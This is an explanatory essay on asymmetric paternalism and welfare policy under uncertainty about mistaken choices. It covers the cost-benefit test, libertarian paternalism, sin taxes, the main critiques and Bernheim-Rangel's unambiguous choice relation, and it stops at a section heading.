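# Asymmetric Paternalism and Policies Robust to Uncertainty About Which Choices Reflect Welfare

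## What asymmetric paternalism is and the problem it answers

Asymmetric paternalism is an approach to regulation from behavioral economics, the study of how people's decisions depart from perfect rationality. A policy is asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly benefits people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who do not. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) gave the idea its name.

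A required wait before a large purchase shows how such a policy can work. Suppose a law makes every piano sale final only after three days. On a Saturday, two people in a shop each agree to pay $8,000 for the same model. One has played for years and has tried a dozen instruments. Because of the law, she loses three evenings of playing and is somewhat irritated. The other came in to get out of the rain, heard a demonstration and signed. By Tuesday he has thought about the money and his lack of free time, and he cancels. If he is right on Tuesday, and the piano would have been worth only $5,000 to him, the wait has spared him a $3,000 loss.

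On Saturday, though, the two sales look the same. Both buyers want the piano, and both would be annoyed if the salesman asked whether they were sure. A legislature cannot write a law for the second buyer alone, because nobody in the shop, including him, can tell which buyer he is. Asymmetric paternalism is a proposal to handle such cases with a policy that does little harm to a buyer whose purchase was right.

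### Why choices alone cannot show who is mistaken

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyzes paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will improve their welfare. The piano law fits this definition if its only purpose is to protect the buyer. John Stuart Mill ruled out such laws in *On Liberty* (1859), holding that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to use power against their will. Sunstein (2013) argues in *The Storrs Lectures* that behavioral research reopens the question, because it has found people making choices against their own interest even when the stakes are high.

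Economists had their own reasons to avoid paternalism. *Regulation for Conservatives* begins with the familiar grounds for regulation, which are redistribution and externalities, the costs that people impose on others without taking them into account. Paternalistic policy needs a further ground, which Loewenstein and Haisley (2008), in *The Economist as Therapist*, call internalities, the costs that people impose on themselves without taking them into account. To identify an internality, an economist has to judge that someone chose badly, and the standard method of welfare economics does not allow that judgment.

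The method is revealed preference, which infers people's welfare from their choices. If the pianist pays $8,000, the piano must be worth at least $8,000 to her. Its attraction is that no official has to guess what anybody wants, but it also assumes that every voluntary choice is a good one. Loewenstein and Haisley give the example of families who pay on average $1,000 a year to finance credit card debt. An economist who holds strictly to revealed preference must conclude that these families are trading present against future sensibly, whatever the families themselves may think. They point out that a measure that assumes people make no errors cannot be used to find errors. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Studying Optimal Paternalism*, say more bluntly that economists deserve to be ignored if they insist that heroin addiction must be optimal for addicts "merely because they have chosen to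 do it".

Choice reversals make it difficult to keep the method and drop only the worst cases. A choice reversal occurs when a person chooses x over y in one frame and y over x in another. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as timing, wording or a default, that changes what people choose but not what the options are worth to them. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) gives a medical example. Patients who are told that 90 percent of those who have a procedure are alive after five years are far more likely to agree to it than patients who are told that 10 percent are dead, although the two statements are equivalent. The wording affects doctors too, so experience does not obviously remove the effect.

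The second piano buyer also reversed his choice, and the frame was the day of the week. He chose the piano on Saturday and the money on Tuesday. The story above sided with Tuesday only conditionally, since either choice could have been the mistake. Perhaps the demonstration carried him away on Saturday. Or perhaps he saw clearly that day that he had always wanted to play, and on Tuesday a bad day at work and an electricity bill made him timid. Both choices are equally his, and an observer can't tell from them alone which one reflects his welfare. When O'Donoghue and Rabin model people who overweight immediate pleasure, they treat the pull of the immediate as an error and the person's long-run preference as the standard. That is often plausible, but it is the economist's judgment.

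Economists also have not agreed on what should replace revealed preference. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a survey and critique of the field, lists six approaches in use, including classifying some choices as mistakes, relying on people's reports of their own happiness, and finding a way to still respect people's choices when those choices conflict.

### Mistaken choosers and deliberate choosers

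A bias is the difference between what an option seems worth to a person when they choose and what it is worth to them. The pianist's bias was zero. If the piano seemed worth $10,000 to the second buyer on Saturday but was worth $5,000 to them, their bias was $5,000.

A mistaken chooser is someone whose choice in a given situation does not serve their own interests, and a deliberate chooser is someone whose choice does. Bias and mistake usually go together, but a biased person can still choose well. If the piano had cost $4,000, the second buyer would still have overvalued it by $5,000, but buying it would have served his interests. He would then have been a deliberate chooser even though he hardly deliberated, because the term here describes how the choice fits the person's interests, not how long they thought.

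The choice of remedy for a bias depends on its source. Loewenstein and Haisley distinguish errors caused by a lack of information or computing ability from errors people make knowingly. A worker may not realize that an employer's matching pension contribution is free money, so telling the worker about the match might be enough. Smokers mostly know the risks, and many spend large amounts of time and money trying to quit, so another warning about cancer probably would not be enough.

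The same person can choose well in one decision and badly in another, so the definitions do not divide people into the sensible and the foolish. The pianist who shops carefully for instruments may have neglected her retirement savings for a decade, and the impulsive buyer may read every line of an insurance contract. Sunstein and Thaler expect people to choose better where they have experience and good information, as with ice-cream flavors, than where they have neither, as with medical treatments and investments.

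*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) makes the same point more sharply with a model of people who must do a task exactly once and who give extra weight to the present. Some of them, the sophisticated, foresee their future lapses of self-control, and others, the naive, do not. When the burden of the task is immediate, as with filling in a tax return, a small present bias can severely harm only the naive, who put the job off each day because they believe they will do it tomorrow. The reverse holds when the reward is immediate, as with drinking a bottle of wine that improves with age. A sophisticated owner expects to give in next month anyway, sees less point in holding out now, and drinks it too early. A naive owner expects to wait, which makes waiting seem worthwhile. The same present bias, with the same degree of self-knowledge, can therefore be nearly harmless in one situation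 and very harmful in another. A policy that sorted people into types and protected the weak type would not account for this.

### From "cautious" to "asymmetric" paternalism

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed the core of the idea in 1999, in a chapter on procrastination and retirement saving for Brookings' *Behavioral Dimensions of Retirement Economics*. They showed that procrastination can cause very large economic losses. They proposed "cautious paternalism", which means looking for policies that are valuable if people are making errors and do relatively little harm if people are fully rational.

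Four years later both joined Colin Camerer, Issacharoff and George Loewenstein in turning this into a general principle for regulation. Cautious paternalism is about an adviser who does not know whether people err, while asymmetric paternalism is about a population in which some people err and others do not. The reasoning is much the same, because a one-in-five chance that a buyer is mistaken calls for the same sort of policy as a crowd in which one buyer in five is mistaken. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, formalize a related idea. Their planner does not know which frame reveals a person's true preferences, and they treat the frames within one person much as welfare economics treats different people.

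Camerer and colleagues argued to committed antipaternalists that some regulation should be acceptable even to someone who doubts that people make many mistakes, because it does so little harm if the doubt is correct. They also asked enthusiasts for intervention, including fellow behavioral economists, to consider how a policy affects people who already choose well.

They had two worries about the enthusiasts. The first was that many people do not make the mistakes in question. An experiment may find a framing effect on average even though many subjects do not show it, and a law designed around the average applies to everyone. The second was that the research was at an early stage. Researchers had documented many errors in the laboratory but knew much less about when people make them elsewhere, how large they are, or whether there is a good reason for what looks like an error. Both worries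 are reasons to prefer policies that do little harm if the diagnosis of error turns out to be wrong.

Loewenstein and Haisley use the 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account, to show how the argument is supposed to persuade both sides. Suppose an employer enrolls new workers automatically and lets them opt out. If defaults influence people, contrary to conventional economics, the change may help workers who would never have got round to signing up. If defaults don't influence people, it changes nothing and costs almost nothing. An economist who believes people are rational should therefore regard it as a minor nuisance at worst. The US Congress encouraged automatic enrollment in the Pension Protection Act of 2006, which passed with support from both parties in an otherwise bitter year.

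The argument is perhaps a little too neat, because it leaves out workers who should pay off expensive debts before saving but stay enrolled out of inertia. The default makes them worse off. Whether a policy is really asymmetric depends on how many such people there are, which is an empirical question.

Neither audience has been fully persuaded. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, divides the participants in the current debate into coercive paternalists, libertarian paternalists and antipaternalists. Some antipaternalists still hold that choices outsiders see as mistakes may reflect what people want. People who eat brownies, for example, may just like them. Coercive paternalists complain that gentle measures often achieve little, and they see no reason to settle for small changes when a mandate could solve the problem. Sunstein tentatively counts Loewenstein, one of the five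 who wrote the 2003 article, among the coercive paternalists.

### Four kinds of policy

Camerer and colleagues discuss four kinds of policy, from least to most intrusive. Their applications come from retirement saving, consumer protection and family law.

1. **Defaults.** A rule settles what happens to people who do nothing, as automatic enrollment does. A deliberate chooser who wants something else has to fill in a form.
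2. **Information.** The state requires sellers to disclose a fact or to present it in a clearer way, such as the yearly interest rate on a rent-to-own sofa. A deliberate chooser can skip it, though somebody has to pay for producing it.
3. **Cooling-off periods.** A decision takes effect only after a wait, or the person can reverse it for some days afterwards. Here the deliberate chooser may lose time that no amount of form-filling will give back. How much a wait helps depends on how fast the bias fades, which a model of waiting can make precise.
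4. **Limits on choice.** The law takes an option away or restricts it. A cap on interest rates protects the borrower who has misjudged a loan, and it also shuts out the borrower who understood the terms and had good reason to accept them.

These kinds of policy are ordered roughly by how hard they make it for a deliberate chooser to get what she wanted anyway. The first requires a signature, the second a page of reading, and the third a three-day wait, while the last prevents her from getting it at all. But a default that is hard to opt out of could easily burden people more than a cap that almost nobody reaches.

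Pure cases, which leave deliberate choosers no worse off, are therefore uncommon toward the bottom of the list. Camerer and colleagues accept this, and for the impure cases they use an inequality that weighs the gains to mistaken choosers against the losses to everyone else.

### How libertarian paternalism differs

In the same year, the law professor Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler published a closely related proposal called libertarian paternalism. The two groups worked in parallel and knew of each other's drafts. Loewenstein and Haisley call both ideas "light" paternalism because both aim to steer people with as little coercion as possible. Proponents of both often use automatic enrollment as an example.

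Sunstein and Thaler argue mainly from the claim that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria director notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She has to put something first. She could choose the order that makes customers better off, a random order, the order that makes them as fat as possible, or the order that gives them what they would have chosen on their own. She may be unable to do the last, because if the order itself shapes what people choose, they may have no prior choice for her to copy. She may as well choose the order that makes them better off, so long as they remain free to take something else. This freedom to opt out makes the proposal libertarian. In *Libertarian Welfarism*, Korobkin (2009) likewise explains that the name reflects a balance between a paternalist's goal and the protection of individual choice.

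The test for libertarian paternalism is whether people can still choose otherwise, whereas the asymmetric test is how much the policy harms people who were already choosing well. Sunstein and Thaler say that libertarian paternalism "may or may not be asymmetric". For example, a revolting photograph on every cake box leaves everyone free to buy cake, but it spoils the pleasure of people who eat cake rarely and know what they are doing. Conversely, suppose that a pension plan offers two identical funds, one with higher fees, and a regulator bans the more expensive one. A strict libertarian must dislike the ban because it removes an option, but it does practically no harm to deliberate choosers, since none of them would have picked that fund. The piano law falls between these cases because it stops people from taking a piano home on the day but lets anyone who still wants it on Tuesday have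 it.

A deeper difference is that asymmetric paternalism assumes there is a fact about whether the piano serves the second buyer's interests, even if no regulator can observe it. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that people always have preferences before someone arranges the options. Where people have no such preferences, there may be no mistaken choosers to help, or at least none whom their own preferences could identify. In later work, Sunstein says that nudges (changes in how options are presented that leave prices and the set of options alone) should make people better off "as judged by themselves". That standard doesn't settle which day's judgment should count for the man who wanted the piano on Saturday and the money on Tuesday. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel address such conflicts by ranking one option above another only where a person's choices never conflict. The man's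 choices about the piano do conflict, so their approach would not rank his options.

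## The cost-benefit test and its critics

Camerer and colleagues put the trade-off between mistaken and deliberate choosers into one inequality. A policy passes their test if

pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0.

Here p is the share of people who err, B is their average gain, and C is the average cost to people who do not err. I is the cost of implementing the policy and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits, both per person covered by the policy. Any cost-benefit analysis with two groups would look much like this.

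Solving for p gives the break-even share, the smallest share of mistaken choosers at which the policy is worth having:

p* = (C + I − ΔΠ) / (B + C).

Suppose a policy is worth $100 to each person who would choose by mistake, costs each person who chooses deliberately $1, costs $2 per person to run, and leaves profits unchanged. Then p* is 3/101, so its benefits exceed its costs if more than about 3 percent of people would choose by mistake.

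With a threshold that low, people who disagree about human rationality can still agree on the policy. For example, a skeptic might think that 5 percent of people err, and an enthusiast might think that half do. The table gives the net benefit per person that each should expect when C is $1 and when it is $20.

| Belief about p | C = $1 | C = $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic: 5% err | +$2.05 | −$16.00 |
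| Enthusiast: 50% err | +$47.50 | +$38.00 |

When C is $1, both should vote for the policy, even though they disagree about how much good it does. When C is $20, the threshold rises to about 18 percent, and the skeptic should vote against it.

This agreement is more fragile than it looks, because antipaternalists often question the size of B as well as p. If mistaken choosers gain only $10, the threshold is 27 percent even when C is $1. Someone who thinks most apparent mistakes are just unusual tastes will put B near zero, and no value of p is then high enough to pass the test.

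### Why firms' profits are in the test

Camerer and colleagues admit that their policies will rarely be Pareto improvements, changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Even if no consumer loses anything, a firm that profited from people's mistakes will earn less.

Under the piano law, suppose the three lost evenings cost the pianist $60, the wait saves the mistaken buyer $3,000, and the shop makes $1,000 on each piano. Ignoring the shop and the cost of running the law, the break-even share of mistaken buyers is about 2 percent. If every cancellation also costs the shop its $1,000, the share rises to about 3 percent. The law still passes the test easily because most of the mistaken buyer's loss was waste, as the piano cost more to make and sell than it was worth to him.

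The result is different when the mistake only transfers money. If a worker picks the more expensive of two identical pension funds, the fund company gains what the worker loses. A rule that prevents the mistake then adds as much to pB as it subtracts from ΔΠ, so any administrative cost makes it fail the test. Many people would want the rule anyway. To justify it, they would have to give less weight to profits from customers' errors, whereas the inequality weights every dollar equally.

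### A default that is nearly free to refuse

Camerer and colleagues' example of a policy with C close to zero comes from car insurance. Around 1990, New Jersey and Pennsylvania let drivers choose between a cheaper policy that limited their right to sue after an accident and a more expensive one with the full right. New Jersey drivers got the limited right by default, and only about 20 percent paid for the full one. Pennsylvania drivers got the full right by default, and about 75 percent kept it.

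A driver who knew what she wanted could get it in either state by filling in a form, so the default put almost no burden on her. Unless drivers in the two states wanted very different things, the default also determined the choice for roughly half of them. The test favors policies like this, which have a large effect on people who don't attend to the decision and hardly any on people who do.

But a large effect isn't necessarily a large benefit. Judging by the figures, many drivers in at least one state probably had the wrong policy, or many hardly cared which they had, but we can't tell which state chose the better default. If most drivers would be better off with the cheaper policy, Pennsylvania's default made inattentive drivers pay for a right they did not value, and B was negative for them. A low C protects only attentive people from a badly chosen default and leaves inattentive people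 with the full harm.

### Why a small tax does little harm

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006), in *Optimal sin taxes*, argue that a small tax can qualify as asymmetric paternalism, even though a tax is harder to avoid than a default. They take the standard economic theory of taxation, drop its assumption that everybody has complete self-control, and apply it to food that people may eat too much of by their own judgment.

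A simplified version with straight-line demand shows the reasoning. Suppose a person buys one kilo less of potato chips a month for each $1 added to the price per kilo. An unbiased person buys one kilo a month. A biased person overvalues chips by γ = $1 a kilo when in the shop, and so buys two. The government adds a tax of t = $0.10 a kilo and returns each person's tax as a lump sum, so the only lasting effect is on how much people buy. Each person buys a tenth of a kilo less.

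The unbiased buyer gives up chips that were worth barely more than their price. The first gram given up was worth exactly its price and the last was worth 10 cents a kilo more, so the buyer loses an average of 5 cents a kilo on a tenth of a kilo. The total loss is t²/2, or half a cent a month.

The biased buyer gives up a tenth of a kilo of chips that were worth between 90 cents and $1 a kilo less than they cost, and so gains γt − t²/2, or 9.5 cents. The tax therefore does more good than harm if the share of people who are biased is above t/(2γ), which here is 5 percent.

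Halving the tax cuts the unbiased buyer's loss to a quarter but only about halves the biased buyer's gain, so the break-even share falls to 2.5 percent. Economists call the loss second-order and the gain first-order because the loss becomes negligible next to the gain as the tax shrinks. But the cost of collecting the tax does not shrink with it. If a fifth of people are biased, the 10-cent tax yields an average net gain of 1.5 cents a month before collection costs, so it would fail the full inequality if collection cost 2 cents a person.

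The best tax may not be tiny, either. In *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005) calculate the best tax on a bag of chips whose future health cost is twice its price. If half the population gives future costs 99 percent of their proper weight, the best tax is 1.5 percent of the price. If the weight is 90 percent, the best tax is about 15 percent. They conjecture that even a tax of 20 or 30 percent would do little harm to fully rational people, though they call this an open empirical question. These calculations assume that the government knows how bias is distributed, and setting a corrective tax without that knowledge is harder.

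### Who pays for other people's mistakes

Adding up gains and losses does not show whether it is fair to impose the losses. Mitchell (2005), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is an Oxymoron*, objects that such policies redistribute from people who choose carefully to people who do not. He is criticizing Sunstein and Thaler, but his objection applies even more directly to the inequality, since (1 − p)C is by definition a cost to people who were not making a mistake. The pianist, for example, might reasonably object to losing three evenings to protect a stranger who can't resist a demonstration.

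One reply is that the direction of the transfer depends on the design. In the chips example, each person got back what they had paid. Suppose instead that the government divides the revenue equally, and that a fifth of people are biased. An unbiased person pays 9 cents a month in tax, a biased person pays 19 cents, and each receives 11 cents. The unbiased person gains 2 cents on the transfer and loses half a cent from buying less, so the tax leaves them 1.5 cents better off. The biased person loses 8 cents on the transfer and gains 9.5 cents from buying less, also a net gain of 1.5 cents.

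The exact tie comes from the simple example. In general, O'Donoghue and Rabin find that fully self-controlled people can quite easily gain on average, and that the people who may lose are the ones the tax is meant to help. Equal sharing answers Mitchell's complaint but risks creating the opposite one, because people whose self-control is weak enough keep buying the taxed good and so finance a transfer to everyone else.

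Markets also redistribute between the two groups without regulation. A bank that earns a lot from overdraft fees can offer free accounts, so forgetful customers subsidize careful ones. If a rule reduces those fees, the bank may start charging for accounts, but careful customers would lose only the subsidy they had received from other people's mistakes. The pianist, however, gets nothing in return for her three evenings, and for waiting periods the only answer to Mitchell is that the burden is small.

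Another complaint is that C leaves out liberty. Wright and Ginsburg (2012), in *Behavioral Law and Economics*, point out that asymmetric paternalism, unlike the libertarian kind, does not commit to avoiding infringements of autonomy. They argue that the freedom to err is valuable both for welfare and in itself. A defender could add the annoyance of being managed to C, which would raise C considerably for some people. This will not satisfy anyone who sees liberty as a limit on what the state may do, because on that view no value of B is large enough to justify an infringement.

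### What a regulator would have to know

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, grant the findings of behavioral economics for the sake of argument and deny that a regulator could use them. Their model is Friedrich Hayek's critique of socialist planning, which held that a planner could never gather the knowledge that is scattered among millions of people. They list six things a paternalist must know:

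1. what people's true preferences are
2. how large each bias is
3. what people already do to correct their own biases
4. how several biases in one person interact
5. whether the policy will weaken people's self-control
6. how all of this varies across the population

The fourth item weakens the simple tax argument most. A smoker may care too little about the future and also overestimate the risk of cancer. If the second error is larger, he smokes too little by his own standards, and a regulator who has measured only his impatience will push him to smoke even less. O'Donoghue and Rabin raise the same worry as a third concern about paternalism, alongside harm to people who choose well and ignorance of what people want.

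In the chips example, someone who undervalues chips by 50 cents a kilo buys only half a kilo, and the tax makes them cut back by another tenth of a kilo. They lose 5.5 cents a month, slightly more than the 4.5 cents gained by someone who overvalues chips by 50 cents. If the two types are equally common, the tax does net harm. The result that losses are second-order holds only for people who choose correctly, and the loss is first-order for people who already consume too little.

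On the other hand, the example suggests that a regulator doesn't need everything on the full list. If demand is linear and all buyers respond equally to price, the average gain from the tax depends only on the average bias, so the regulator doesn't need to know each buyer's bias. A small tax passes the test if the average bias is clearly positive, even if its size is uncertain. Rizzo and Whitman would answer that responses are not equal. Some overeaters will ignore a fat tax while some people with no problem cut back, so the average bias in the population may be a poor guide to the bias of the people whose behavior the tax changes. That is a fair objection, and regulators should measure how much responses vary before setting a tax.

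They also doubt that a regulator could grant exemptions to people who need no help, because it would have to know who those people are. O'Donoghue and Rabin's sin license is one way around this problem. The government sets a high tax on chips and sells, for one cent, a license to buy them tax-free in future. Craving for immediate pleasure does not distort people's decisions about the future, so only those who think they should be eating chips buy the license. People thus exempt themselves, and in the simplest version of the model everybody consumes almost optimally. The scheme works less well outside that version. Someone who has lost their license or is new in town faces the high tax, and someone who is unusually hungry when deciding may buy a license they will regret.

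In *Hayekian Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein proposes that officials learn what people want from the choices people make when well informed and free of obvious biases. Rizzo and Whitman reply in *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics* that this has not solved the knowledge problem.

### Officials make mistakes too

Even a regulator who could get the knowledge might not use it well. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, accepts that people make many errors and concludes that this should make us trust governments less. He imagines identical people deciding whether to smoke. Letting the government decide for them helps only if it is more likely than they are to know how harmful smoking is.

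He gives three reasons to doubt that it is. First, an official will not work as hard to get a stranger's decision right as the stranger would. Second, it is probably cheaper to mislead a few officials than millions of consumers. In 2004, ten American companies each spent more on advertising than all the candidates for Congress and the presidency raised. Third, voters have almost no reason to inform themselves, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. In a 1998 Pew poll, 63 percent of Americans thought that the government spent more on foreign aid than on Medicare, the health program for older people.

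The advertising comparison is weak evidence, as Glaeser partly concedes, because total spending does not show what it costs to change one more mind. He also concedes that a government can spread the cost of research over a whole population. *Expert Paternalism*, a law review article on this debate, also argues that experts decide better than laypeople even when both have similar biases.

A more direct reply is that in Glaeser's example, either smokers decide for themselves or the government decides for them, while an asymmetric policy leaves most of the decision with the individual. If an official wrongly believes that buying a piano is a common mistake, the pianist still gets her piano on Tuesday. The case for keeping C small therefore holds whether we are worried about buyers' mistakes or officials'.

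However, Glaeser thinks gentle methods can also be harmful. Following an unpublished paper by Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, he compares a campaign that makes people feel guilty about a habit to a tax that raises no revenue. In the chips example, suppose a campaign makes people feel 10 cents' worth of guilt for each kilo they eat. They cut back exactly as they would under the 10-cent tax, but there is no revenue to return to them. The unbiased buyer now loses 9.5 cents a month, compared with half a cent under the tax. The biased buyer gains 9.5 cents from eating less but suffers 19 cents' worth of guilt over the rest, and so is also 9.5 cents worse off. The campaign leaves everybody free to choose but harms both groups, while the tax, which people usually regard as more intrusive, does almost no harm. Glaeser adds that voters can see the size of a tax and object to it, which is difficult with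 a persuasion campaign.

### Weaker incentives to learn

The inequality treats p as fixed, but a policy may change how many people err. Klick and Mitchell (2006), in *Government Regulation of Irrationality*, use the term "cognitive hazard" for the possibility that a bias becomes more harmful when people are shielded from its effects. For example, a man who gets stuck with an unwanted piano may be more careful about later purchases, but he may never learn that caution if the law lets him cancel the sale. Epstein (2018), in *The Dangerous Allure of Libertarian Paternalism*, likewise stresses that people who make mistakes change their habits and ask family, friends and professionals for advice.

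Some experimental evidence points to a related effect. Rizzo and Whitman describe a study in which researchers offered students a useful test of their mental abilities at night, in some cases at 1 a.m. Students offered no money talked themselves into taking it by deciding that the test was important, but students offered $20 did not. The payment seems to have replaced an effort they would otherwise have made themselves.

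Rizzo and Whitman also argue that self-control works like a muscle, so a policy that spares people effort in one area will weaken their self-control in others. Later evidence has cast doubt on this argument. It relies on research into "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control temporarily uses it up, and when Hagger and colleagues (2016) repeated a standard experiment in 23 laboratories, they found an effect close to zero.

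How much the loss of learning matters probably depends on the decision. People who buy lunch every day get quick feedback and many chances to improve. Someone who saves too little for retirement finds out at 65, when the lesson is of little use. The objection is therefore stronger against protecting people from small, frequent mistakes than against protecting them from large, rare ones.

### Small steps that grow

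Whitman argues in *The Rise of the New Paternalism* that a harmless policy may lead to harmful ones. People tolerate small changes, and each change becomes the baseline against which the next looks moderate. Interest groups also push for more intervention, as when financial firms lobby for policies that get people to save more. His main example is smoking, which governments banned first on airplanes and later in restaurants and bars.

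Thaler replies to Whitman that there is no evidence of such a slope. He argues that smoking bans are not paternalistic, since they mostly protect other people from smoke, and that they have not led to similar crackdowns elsewhere. He adds that the United States repealed Prohibition once people had seen how it worked. Klick, the law professor who co-wrote the article on cognitive hazard, objects that Prohibition was itself the end of a slippery slope that began with voluntary pledges not to drink and continued with local and state bans. The psychologist Shane Frederick suggests that the process may correct itself, because if a warning sign at a dangerous river prevents drownings, people will see less need to ban swimming.

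Whitman argues that the risk should be counted among the costs, not that it should defeat every proposal. This is hard to reject, and it matters most to the people whom asymmetric paternalism was supposed to win over. The skeptic in the first example expected a net benefit of $2.05 a head. If adopting the policy creates a 5 percent chance of a later one that does $41 of harm a head, the expected harm cancels that benefit. The same risk would reduce the enthusiast's expected benefit only from $47.50 to $45.45.

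Retirement saving has since provided a partial test of Whitman's prediction that mandatory automatic enrollment with a right to opt out would come to seem like the minimum, that automatic increases in contributions would follow, and that workers would eventually lose the right to opt out. In 2006 Congress only encouraged employers to enroll workers automatically. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 required automatic enrollment in most new 401(k) plans, with contributions that rise by one percentage point a year until they reach at least 10 percent of pay, though workers can still opt out.

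## Pareto tests based on choices that never conflict

To use the cost-benefit inequality, a regulator has to say which choices are errors and how much harm they do. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, put off that judgment for as long as possible. They rank one option above another for a person only if the person's choices between the two never conflict. A policy passes their test if it moves some people up their own rankings and leaves everyone else where they were. This test is stricter than the inequality, because a large gain to one person can't make up for a small loss to another, but a regulator needs to know much less to apply it.

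### Building the ranking

Economists can read revealed preference in two ways. On one reading, a person has true preferences and her choices are evidence of them. On the other, "x is better for her than y" just means that she would choose x over y. Bernheim and Rangel adopt the second reading, so they don't have to determine which of a person's conflicting choices expresses her true preference. The economist Robert Sugden has criticized behavioral welfare economics and proposed judging policies by people's opportunities instead. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands his criticism.

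The framework has four parts:

- A menu X is the set of options open to the person, given the information available to her.
- An ancillary condition d is Bernheim and Rangel's term for a frame. The pair (X, d) is a choice situation.
- The choice correspondence C(X, d) gives the options she is willing to choose from X in frame d. Usually there is only one.
- The welfare-relevant domain G is the set of choice situations whose choices count as evidence of her welfare.

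They assume that she always chooses something and that every finite menu appears in G in at least one frame. Nobody observes that many choices, so in practice an economist observes some and uses a model of behavior to predict the rest.

It is not always obvious whether a feature of a choice belongs to the option or the frame. If a dessert is described as "cake chosen at the table", then somebody who picks fruit the day before and cake at the table has not reversed a choice, because the options were different. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if the planner picks it, so color belongs to the option. If the planner picks the cake, the person has no longer chosen it at the table, so the moment of choosing belongs to the frame.

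Under the unambiguous choice relation P*, option x ranks above option y, written xP*y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. Formally, y is not in C(X, d) for any choice situation (X, d) in G whose menu X contains both options.

Suppose that Dana chooses among cake, fruit and nothing, sometimes on the spot and sometimes a day ahead:

| Menu | On the spot | A day ahead |
|---|---|---|
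| cake, nothing | cake | cake |
| fruit, nothing | fruit | fruit |
| cake, fruit | cake | fruit |
| cake, fruit, nothing | cake | fruit |

If all these choices count, cake and fruit both rank above nothing, because she never chooses nothing when she could have either. Cake and fruit are unranked because she sometimes chooses each over the other, but this does not make them equally good. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the fruit would lead her to choose it, but here she might still take the cake when choosing on the spot.

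A conflict on any menu is enough to leave a pair of options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Strawberry jam and nothing are then unranked, because his choices alone can't show whether he is better off with nothing or was overwhelmed by the full shelf.

### What the theorems prove

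A ranking that runs in a circle is useless for policy, because if a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, a planner could keep making "improvements" and end up back at the start. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never does this, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose it did, and put a, b and c on one menu. She can't choose b because a is there, c because b is there, or a because c is there. But she always chooses something, so P* can't run in a circle. The same argument works for circles of any length. Their Theorem 1 extends the result to chains in which some steps are only "no worse", meaning that she is never willing to choose the old option without also being willing to choose the new one.

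The proof depends on G including the three-way menu. Someone might pick a over b, b over c, and c over a when she sees two options at a time. A ranking based on these pairs alone would contain a cycle. But if she picks a when she sees all three, she has chosen a with c available as well as c with a available. The ranking then no longer compares a and c, which removes the cycle.

In the same example, a ranks above b and b above c, but a and c are unranked. So the result of two successive improvements may not rank above the starting point. By Theorem 1, it can't rank below the starting point either, which is probably the least one should require of a standard for policy.

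Theorem 2 explains why Bernheim and Rangel chose P* and not a ranking that compares more pairs. Call an option an individual welfare optimum on a menu if nothing else on the menu ranks above it. (They call this a weak optimum.) A ranking never overrules choice if everything the person chooses from a menu, in any frame in G, is an individual welfare optimum on that menu. P* has this property, and so does a ranking that compares nothing. P* is the most discerning ranking with the property, so any ranking that compares more pairs must overrule a choice somewhere. For example, Dana sometimes takes cake when fruit is available, so a ranking that puts fruit above cake overrules one of her choices.

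In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim restates the result as three requirements that only P* meets. The ranking must have no cycles, it must put x above y whenever the person never chooses y over x, and it must not imply that any choice in G is improvable. The last two are enough, because the second requires every comparison that P* makes and the third rules out all others.

### From one person to a policy

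Bernheim and Rangel adapt Pareto optimality to use P*. An outcome is a weak generalized Pareto optimum if no feasible alternative is better by P* for everyone. It is a strict one if no feasible alternative is better by P* for someone and no worse for everyone else. A policy passes the test based on the strict version if it makes at least one person's outcome better by P* and leaves everyone else's better or unchanged.

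Suppose an office canteen serves nothing to people who forget to order, and throws away its leftover fruit. Dana forgets to order. Giving her the fruit passes the test, because fruit ranks above no food for her and everybody else eats what they would have eaten. If she had ordered cake, replacing it with fruit would fail. Replacing fruit with cake would fail too, so the test favors neither health nor pleasure.

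Even a small cost can make a policy fail the Pareto test. If the canteen raised all its prices by a cent to pay for the extra fruit, everyone who paid the cent and got nothing for it would be worse off. The piano law fails in the same way. The pianist would presumably never choose to wait three days for a piano that she could take home now, so the law makes her worse off, whatever it does for the man who came in from the rain. Her $60 cost was small next to his $3,000 in the inequality, but it is enough to make the law fail the Pareto test. Few laws could pass, so I think the ranking is more useful for establishing which individual gains and losses are beyond dispute before anyone adds them up.

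### Why no policy can improve on a choice that counts

If Dana takes cake from a menu that includes fruit, and that choice is in G, then fruit cannot rank above cake for her. Bernheim and Rangel show in their Observation 1 that everything a person chooses inside G is a welfare optimum on the menu she chose it from, so by this standard no intervention can improve on such a choice.

A nudge changes the frame but not the menu, so the person's old and new choices come from the same menu. If both frames count, the new choice can't rank above the old one, and the nudge can't pass the Pareto test.

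Bernheim and Rangel prove that if every choice counts as evidence of welfare, the outcome of a competitive market is a weak generalized Pareto optimum, however inconsistent the consumers are. Suppose some other feasible outcome gave every consumer a bundle that ranked above what they bought. Each of those bundles must have cost more than the consumer could spend, since otherwise they could have bought it and chose not to. Together the bundles would then be worth more at market prices than what firms produced, so some firm could have earned more by producing differently. That contradicts the assumption that firms maximize profit. Pollution and other ordinary market failures still leave room for improvement.

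### Excluding choices

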